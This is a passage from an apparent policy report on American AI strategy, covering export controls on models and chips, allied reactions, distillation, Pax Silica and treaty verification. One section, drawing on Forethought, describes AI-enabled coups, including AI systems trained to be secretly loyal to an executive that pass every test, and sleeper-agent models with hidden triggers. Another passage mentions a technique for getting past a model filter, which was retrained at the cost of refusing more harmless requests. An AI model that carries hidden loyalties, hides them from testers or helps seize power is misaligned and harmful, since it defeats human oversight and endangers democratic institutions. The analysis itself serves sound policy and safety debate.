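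The dispute ended in a bargain. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners still had no access. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

It is not clear that this broke a promise. No treaty guaranteed allies access to American models, and they may not have been the target. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order had more to do with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) called it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable for everyone and used the legal tool available. Neither explanation would reassure an ally much. The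 coalition that Amodei had just proposed needs a leader that considers its partners before acting, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone in Washington considered how the order would affect them.

### How the allies responded

In Europe, politicians with very different views drew the same lesson, that relying on foreign AI is risky. Rennolds (2026) collected their reactions in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, leader of the French far right, and Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, both called for more support for domestic AI. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, pointed out that British researchers had been studying the model. The French AI and Digital Council,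 which advises the French government, described the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

The European Commission was milder. Its spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported a sharper argument among researchers over what sovereignty would require. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Europe lacks both the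 large data centres and the electricity, which is a reason to doubt the Airbus plan.

Building a rival industry would take many years, so Röttger's approach looks more useful in the near term. AI Frontiers adds that allies have bargaining power beyond their own AI models. The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and American companies need more computing capacity, which Europe could host. It also notes that the problem predates Trump. Joe Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which rationed advanced chips by country, put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe, although most of those countries were NATO allies.

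Earlier quarrels had pulled allied AI policy in two directions. Tariffs made some governments more accommodating towards American technology firms. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain kept its tax, and partly for that reason Washington suspended talks in December 2025 on carrying out a technology agreement that covered AI. The Greenland dispute had the opposite effect. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his bid to acquire the island, then withdrew the threat. That month Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

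Five months later, at Évian, Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. He may see no contradiction, since following Washington while preparing to do without it is ordinary hedging. But if every member hedges like this, the leader's promises will secure less cooperation than the plan expects.

### Does Washington want to govern AI risk?

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. The statement was not binding, so the refusal mattered mainly as a sign of attitude. Vice-President JD Vance made the American attitude plain when he told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by worrying about safety. Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests on their most powerful models. In December 2025 he ordered the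 Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The administration then changed course, at least at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information on software vulnerabilities. Ten days later, the government forced a model off the market, three days after its release. To end the dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious attempts to bypass those safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government tests. By September, Trump and Xi were preparing to discuss AI as a danger to both countries.

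So it would be wrong to keep citing Paris as the American position, but the position that replaced it is narrower than the coalition plan needs. The June order responded to hacking and was aimed at foreigners, so it would do nothing about a model that escaped its developers' control inside an American data centre. Bove (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reopening by saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Lutnick's usage is closer to loyalty than to the technical meaning of alignment, which is getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend.

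Anthropic's new promises are also voluntary. According to AI Frontiers, oversight without a federal law is likely to be reactive and politically driven. The new Congress may want such a law, but it will struggle to pass one over the president's objection. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on the November figures the Democrats would need about 35 Republican votes in the House and 13 in the Senate. Until January 2029, American AI policy will therefore depend heavily on what Trump is willing to sign.

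### What each failure would do to the plans

A coalition could survive an undemocratic leader for some time. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO in 1949, and the alliance worked. A coalition with an undemocratic leader could still deny chips to China and get ahead in AI, but it would have trouble at the end, when the leader is supposed to share its power.

If countries couldn't rely on American promises, the harm would come much earlier, when they are deciding whether to join the coalition. Unreliable promises would also weaken a treaty between the United States and China, since China would have the same doubts as the allies and fewer ways to address them. If the United States kept its promises but didn't care about AI risk, the coalition might form and win, then use none of its lead to make AI safer.

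These failures have different remedies. Allies can prepare for an unreliable Washington by writing contracts and building data centres. Indifference to risk can change with one election or one frightening model, as the spring of 2026 suggests. The loss of democracy is the hardest to reverse, because advanced AI could remove the means people have usually used to restore it.

### How AI could make a coup easier

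Amodei fears that AI would free dictators from needing people who might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends this concern to democracies. It argues that leaders' need for soldiers, officials and workers spreads power through a society, and that AI able to outperform top human experts would end that need. One person or a handful of people could then seize a state, even an established democracy.

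Suppose a president orders the army to keep him in office after he has lost an election. Today thousands of officers would have to go along, and any of them could refuse, stall or call a journalist. If autonomous systems did the soldiers' work and put the president's commands above the law, none of those people could refuse. A general strike would fail too if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought thinks this could happen without a plot. In one of its scenarios, a military hurrying to keep up with a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

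A company's chief executive would have to be more devious. He could tell the AI systems that do his firm's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it, and eventually a military would install one of the resulting systems after it had passed every test. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models with a trained-in goal that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

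A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or find gaps in the constitution. It would not need to beat the whole army, since coup plotters have succeeded with a few battalions by keeping other forces from intervening.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the study. The scenarios with loyal machines also assume that governments and armies come to rely on it. Armies are cautious about what they buy, and officers have good reason to resist being replaced. Forethought answers that competition will reduce this caution. If so, racing China would raise the chance of a coup at home, which supporters of a race seldom include among its risks.

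Forethought's main safeguards are these:

- AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and those that do AI research should refuse to insert hidden loyalties.
- Outsiders should audit models, training data and code for such loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop a company's own executives.
- Several independent groups should have access to the most advanced capabilities.
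- Armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no individual should command enough of it to carry out a coup.
- Governments should avoid merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

The last of these conflicts with the joint project Aschenbrenner imagined, in which the United States and its closest allies would build superintelligence together. The advice to use several suppliers would protect a government against one treacherous company, but it would also let that government replace a company that refuses its demands. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A rule that binds every supplier would be harder to get around than one firm's terms of service.

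Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but replies that one person could not remove all of them and that people are less likely to attempt a coup without an easy opportunity. Allied access could be one that a leader could not remove. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before its release, and a foreign agency has no need to please an American president. But allied access would be a check on the US government only if the government could not end it.

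### Would American control be better than Chinese control?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both believe superintelligence would be safer in American hands than in Chinese ones. Their best argument is that more people can say no to an American leader. An American leader would need a coup to gain the power a Chinese leader already has. In 2026 American judges ruled against the president, voters took Congress from his party, and a company publicly disputed a national security order and was back in business within three weeks. None of that could happen in China, where one party controls the army and the courts, and Xi Jinping removed the limit on his own terms as president in 2018.

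The best reply uses Forethought's mechanism. Judges, voters and companies restrain a president because people carry out their decisions. If AI made those people unnecessary, the comparison would be between two small groups of rulers rather than two political systems, and nobody knows today who those rulers would be. Even a good constitution is also a promise only to a country's own citizens. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, and the rest have no vote there. Many of them remember the US invasion of Iraq, while China has not fought a major war since 1979, though its neighbours, especially Taiwan, have reasons not to find that comforting.

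An American victory is still preferable to a Chinese one, because the American system only might lose its checks on power, while the Chinese system already lacks them. This holds unless an American usurper would be much worse than the Chinese leadership, and there is no particular reason to expect that. But it does not settle whether the United States should race, because the chance of a coup makes winning less valuable.

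The invented example of a country choosing between racing and stopping alone can show this with one addition. The odds stay the same, but a victory now has a one-in-four chance of ending in a coup at home, which the country considers exactly as bad as a victory for its rival.

| Value of a rival's victory | Racing, with no risk of a coup | Racing, with a one-in-four risk | Stopping alone |
|---|---|---|---|
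| 20 | 40 | 32.5 | 14 |
| 60 | 45 | 41.25 | 42 |

For someone who dreads a Chinese victory, the risk of a coup does not change whether the United States should race. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but bearable should support racing only if American institutions are secure. For that person, a weaker Congress or a missing safeguard is a reason to slow down, even though they would still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one.

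## Can control of chips and models keep rivals behind?

American controls on chips have probably kept Chinese AI behind, but by months rather than the two or three years some well-placed people claimed in 2024. The controls work because a few companies in allied countries make products that nobody else can make. Those countries were still broadly cooperating in late 2026, but the US government had twice reopened sales it had blocked. Controls on models are much weaker, because a Chinese company can learn a good deal from an American model just by asking it questions.

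### Who makes an AI chip

A modern AI chip depends on at least four countries:

- **Design.** Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* puts its share of the GPU market at 92 per cent.
- **Lithography.** ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. To make the light, the machine fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second.
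- **Fabrication.** TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.
- **Memory.** SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

The United States can control chips made in Taiwan because TSMC's factories use American machines and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign company that makes certain goods with American technology needs an American licence to sell them to China. A company that ignored the rule could lose access to the American technology it depends on.

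Controls on chips and models can keep rivals behind only if supplier countries stay aligned with Washington and Washington doesn't trade the controls away for something else. China must be unable to make its own substitutes or to retaliate so painfully that the controls aren't worth keeping. Taiwan must stay at peace. Compute must also determine who leads in AI, because otherwise a country loses little when it can't buy the chips.

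### What Washington blocked and what it let through

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It also restricts Americans from helping Chinese factories make them. |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more of their own chip-making machines. |
| October 2023 | The US tightens its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China. |
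| December 2024 | The US adds high-bandwidth memory and blacklists about 140 more companies. |
| January 2025 | Joe Biden's AI Diffusion Rule rations chips by country and would require licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Donald Trump's administration drops it in May. |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. |
| July–August 2025 | The US lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. |
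| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, for a 25 per cent cut. |
| November 2026 | The US extends licensing to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. |

The 2022 thresholds required a licence only for chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and went on selling. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these slower chips, the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is at least as much evidence that the first controls were badly drafted as it is that export controls don't work, the conclusion people often draw from it.

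The 2025 reversals are more damaging to the strategy because they came from Washington bargaining with the controls, not from a drafting mistake. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Washington let H20 sales resume as part of a trade deal in which China loosened its limits on rare earths.

China did not want many of the chips. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had H200 licences but deliveries were still negligible. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. If they are right, Beijing's reluctance did more than Washington's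 caution to keep H200s out of China.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could get around a ban on buying chips by renting them. A company in Beijing could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, without any chips entering China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop rivals from using advanced chips remotely. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that rents significant amounts of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers. The licence requirement does not apply to compute used to recommend products or videos.

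The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the bureau thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted to China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this requirement excludes buyers with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower status in the American control system.

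Large numbers of chips were already getting past export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes American scrutiny of one company, Megaspeed, over a reported $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

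SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. That suggests the rule is having some effect, though it is too early to know how much of this business will go ahead in some other way. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually disclaim their own regulations. Together with the report about Kessler, the disclaimer suggests that parts of the administration wanted different policies. The policies are hard to reconcile, since Washington was approving direct sales of H200s to China while requiring a licence for chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company might rent.

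### Rare earths

China also controls a bottleneck. It mines about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes about 90 per cent, the Australian Institute of International Affairs reports. These metals go into the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and factory equipment, including the machines that make chips.

Beijing began with less important materials. In 2023 it required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, in reply to Trump's tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some car factories had to stop work for lack of magnets. The H20 deal followed that summer.

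In October 2025 China went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, even between two other countries. This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China would review exports to makers of advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the new rules, and the United States suspended a recent rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

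America's allies are exposed too. That same October, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factories in China. European carmakers began to run short of basic chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

Washington can still deny China the best chips, but because of China's retaliation, any major tightening of the controls now risks a shortage of minerals in the United States. Other countries can build mines and refineries to reduce that risk, though this will take years.

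### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index that combines many tests. Different models take different tests, so the researchers estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, roughly like this:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))*

Here *s* measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch then counts the months between an American model reaching a given level and the first Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it reported that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

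The index covers only models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, so the real lead may be longer. The lead in everyday usefulness may also differ from the lead on the index, since developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests.

Estimates from 2024 were higher. In April Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that China was perhaps two years behind. In May Eric Schmidt, whose commission had recommended staying two generations ahead in chips, put the American lead at two or three years. In November he told an audience at Harvard that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back and was shocked by how fast it had caught up. These were estimates of the lead at the time rather than forecasts with a date, so they are hard to score strictly. But even the largest gap that Epoch measured was well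 short of two years.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence now think China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, though the site also reported that the United States would keep its advantage in the most powerful base models.

How can the gap be so small when the United States has so much more compute? In 2025 Epoch found about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. But the whole field moves quickly. Epoch's estimates from 2024 imply that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Together that makes a twelvefold improvement each year. A follower with a fifth of the compute catches up to where the leader *was* after:

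*ln(5) ÷ ln(12) = 0.65 years, or about eight months*

The estimated eight-month lead is close to the gap that Epoch measured. The estimate is crude, since it assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do and put the same share of their chips into their biggest models. It still shows that a much longer lead would require a far larger advantage in chips. If stricter enforcement doubled the American advantage to ten to one, the lead would grow only from eight months to 11. A 12-month lead, the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for, would take an advantage of 12 to one, and a 24-month lead would take 144 to one. If progress speeds up, any given advantage in chips will produce a shorter lead.

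So compute does affect who leads, but the plan needs it to matter far more than it seems to.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. In the original version, the weaker model (the student) learns from the probabilities that the stronger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next word. If the teacher puts "Paris" at 90 per cent and "Lyon" at 5, the student learns that "Lyon" is a more sensible mistake than "banana". A company outside the teacher's laboratory usually can't see these probabilities, but it can send the teacher millions of questions, collect the written answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones.

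Distillation is cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000. Export controls are designed to force rivals to use their own scarce chips to make discoveries. Distillation lets them buy some of the results as text, which customs checks can't stop.

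The Next Web reported that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation in September 2026. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

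Observers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying from American models. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered copying the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view looks more plausible. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, it hid the reasoning so that nobody could copy it. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1. It also described a version that learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without first being shown worked examples. The underlying model may well have absorbed some of OpenAI's text from the web, but that would not explain the new method.

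Distillation also has limits, because a rival still needs chips for training and can learn only from models it can access. Its models therefore tend to stay behind the ones they are distilled from. Companies could protect their lead by keeping their best models private, but they would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. Blocking suspicious accounts loses less revenue, although a determined customer can open new ones.

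The law is little help here. The AI Diffusion Rule was the one general attempt to license exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which says it never enforced the rule, formally rescinded it in November. Even if enforced, a limit on weights would not have stopped anyone from collecting a model's answers.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main effort to hold the supplier countries together is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Pax Silica aims to reduce reliance on China at every stage of the supply chain, from minerals to data centres.

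According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. Bean calls it the best-placed grouping of its kind, but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as members, all of which Freedom House rates Not Free. Including them makes sense for controlling a supply chain, where what matters is who owns the mines, ports and data centres, but the group would be a poor basis for the coalition of democracies Amodei wants.

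On 15 November 2026 some of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), following the Financial Times, reported nine signatories. The State Department's list, reproduced in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), has ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to identify and jointly protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to enforce their own national rules more strictly. Five working groups will cover pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and security.

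The declaration does not require them to do any of this. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), notes that there is no shared list of controlled technologies and no binding limit on exports to China. The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm from public records that Congress had provided any of it.

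The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places that matter most to the chip supply chain, were not among the ten. Washington expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared losing freedom to regulate. They also disliked the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now uses for AI in general. The final text has a footnote explaining that some participants take the term to mean artificial intelligence.

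Singapore's position shows that signing Pax Silica may bring little benefit. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its new rule on the day of the signing ceremony, and the rule named Singapore as a country where chips were likely to be diverted. The US government might reasonably reply that a partner with a smuggling problem needs closer checks. But other governments may conclude that joining won't protect them from American controls, which was one of the main reasons to join.

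Beijing's reply, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain. China's stronger argument to the signatories is commercial, since many of them sell a great deal to it.

### Did the controls buy time or build a competitor?

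Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hurt them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them in Malaysia, which they would not do if domestic ones were good enough. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

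Critics answer that the controls gave Huawei its customers. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had good reason to buy from Nvidia, whose chips were better and whose software their engineers already knew. Afterwards they had to consider a domestic supplier, and the revenue helped that supplier improve. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips suggests that it now values this protected market more than better chips, so lifting the controls would probably not restore China's earlier dependence on Nvidia.

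Critics are right that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips, but they overstate how much the controls made China want to produce them. China already wanted to be self-sufficient long before the bans. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and an ambitious self-sufficiency target in 2015. The controls mostly affected how fast it could reach that goal. The limits on chips helped by increasing demand for a substitute, while the limits on machines made one harder to manufacture.

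So far the machines seem to have mattered more. Without EUV, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce the light but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A working Chinese EUV machine would be the clearest sign that the controls were failing, though going from a prototype to reliable mass production could take several more years.

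On balance the controls have probably delayed China, perhaps by a few months in models and several years in chip-making. Whether the delay was worth the drawbacks depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If that happens before about 2030, an earlier Chinese chip industry in the 2030s is a small drawback. If it takes until 2040, the United States may have used up its best source of influence too soon.

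Taiwan complicates both cases. An invasion or blockade could stop TSMC's production, and the United States would lose a much larger supply of advanced chips than China would, because China already gets so few. TSMC's factory in Arizona would replace only part of the lost supply. China's dependence on TSMC gave it another reason to leave Taiwan alone, and the controls have weakened that reason. Chips are only one factor in whether China attacks, but a plan that counts on peace in Taiwan should try not to reduce what China would lose in a war.

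If the controls collapsed, the United States would not lose its lead immediately, because most of the world's AI chips would still be in its data centres and Chinese companies would need time and electricity to install new ones. But even with the controls in place, a lead of seven months is well short of the one or two years that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope for.

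## Can the United States and China agree to limit AI without trusting each other?

The United States and China could probably agree to limit anything large enough to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while each expected the other to cheat, because each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, but a treaty would have to cover small groups of chips and new training methods too, and those are easier to hide. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither had agreed to limit the AI it builds.

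Export controls have given the United States a lead of only months, so a long slowdown would need the kind of verifiable agreement with China that Amodei now says he would support.

### What a treaty would ban

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

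Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
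| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall the published ones, but could not retrain them on a large scale.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Once the chips were running, inspectors could use cameras and power meters, and could rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched.

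The draft also restricts research into better training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across many small sites. Without these restrictions, the cap would soon become ineffective. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ after about four years (log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2).

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. It could respond to violations by monitoring more closely, confiscating chips or imposing sanctions. As a last resort, members could disable a violator's data centres. Some strategists would rely on that threat even without a treaty. The halt would last until researchers had shown that they could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

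Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and grant governments powers they could abuse. They think a race would be worse in every way that matters. They pay less attention to how much inspection the plan would require. Many universities and small companies would need signatures from two rival governments, because 16 H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

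### Four assumptions

The plan depends on four beliefs about states, and all of them are load-bearing:

- **Both governments come to see the danger.** Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.
- **Each can check on the other.** Otherwise an honest government would have to take its rival's word.
- **Few enough states matter.** If the United States paused alone, the draft's estimate is that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and left everyone else free, another country might catch up in a couple of years.
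- **Neither side gains by cheating late.** The halt has to hold even when superintelligence begins to look safe enough to be worth stealing a march.

The third assumption is better supported than the others because so few companies can make advanced chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them, is a difficult case because China claims the island and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. The draft's solution is modeled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

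The plan does not require the two countries' political systems to become more alike, so China could sign and remain a one-party state. In the earlier illustration of Leeds's argument, a democratic leader rejected autocracies as partners because the leader would lose 4 points from a broken promise and gain only 1 from a kept one. If inspections catch a violation early and cut the loss to 1 point, the leader needs a partner that keeps at least half its promises, so an autocracy that keeps 60 per cent is acceptable.

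Still, compliance is easier to check in an open society. American reporters and employees reveal much that their Chinese counterparts could not safely reveal. The draft tries to compensate by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but the Chinese government may find this harder to accept than cameras.

### The missiles that satellites could count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on strategic weapons. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against those missiles. Each government used its own satellites, rather than inspectors on the other's territory, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

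The negotiators limited what satellites could count. Satellites could detect missile silos, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries put several warheads on their missiles, and over the next decade their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads. A compute cap has the same weakness, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find the ideas that let developers do more with each chip.

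Later treaties allowed much closer checks. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. START I, signed in 1991, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and the two sides exchanged data from their missile tests.

This history supports the MIRI plan only up to a point. Leonid Brezhnev accepted monitoring by satellite although he had no interest in liberalising, but Moscow accepted inspectors on this scale only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was opening up the country. The MIRI draft requires inspectors from the start. China's record is somewhat encouraging, since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted that treaty's inspectors ever since without liberalising at home.

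Catching a violation also did not end it quickly. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the ABM Treaty, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. A six-year delay was tolerable for a radar, but an AI project that broke an agreement might be finished in a few months.

### The germs that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned germ weapons completely and had no inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

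The United States had already given up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

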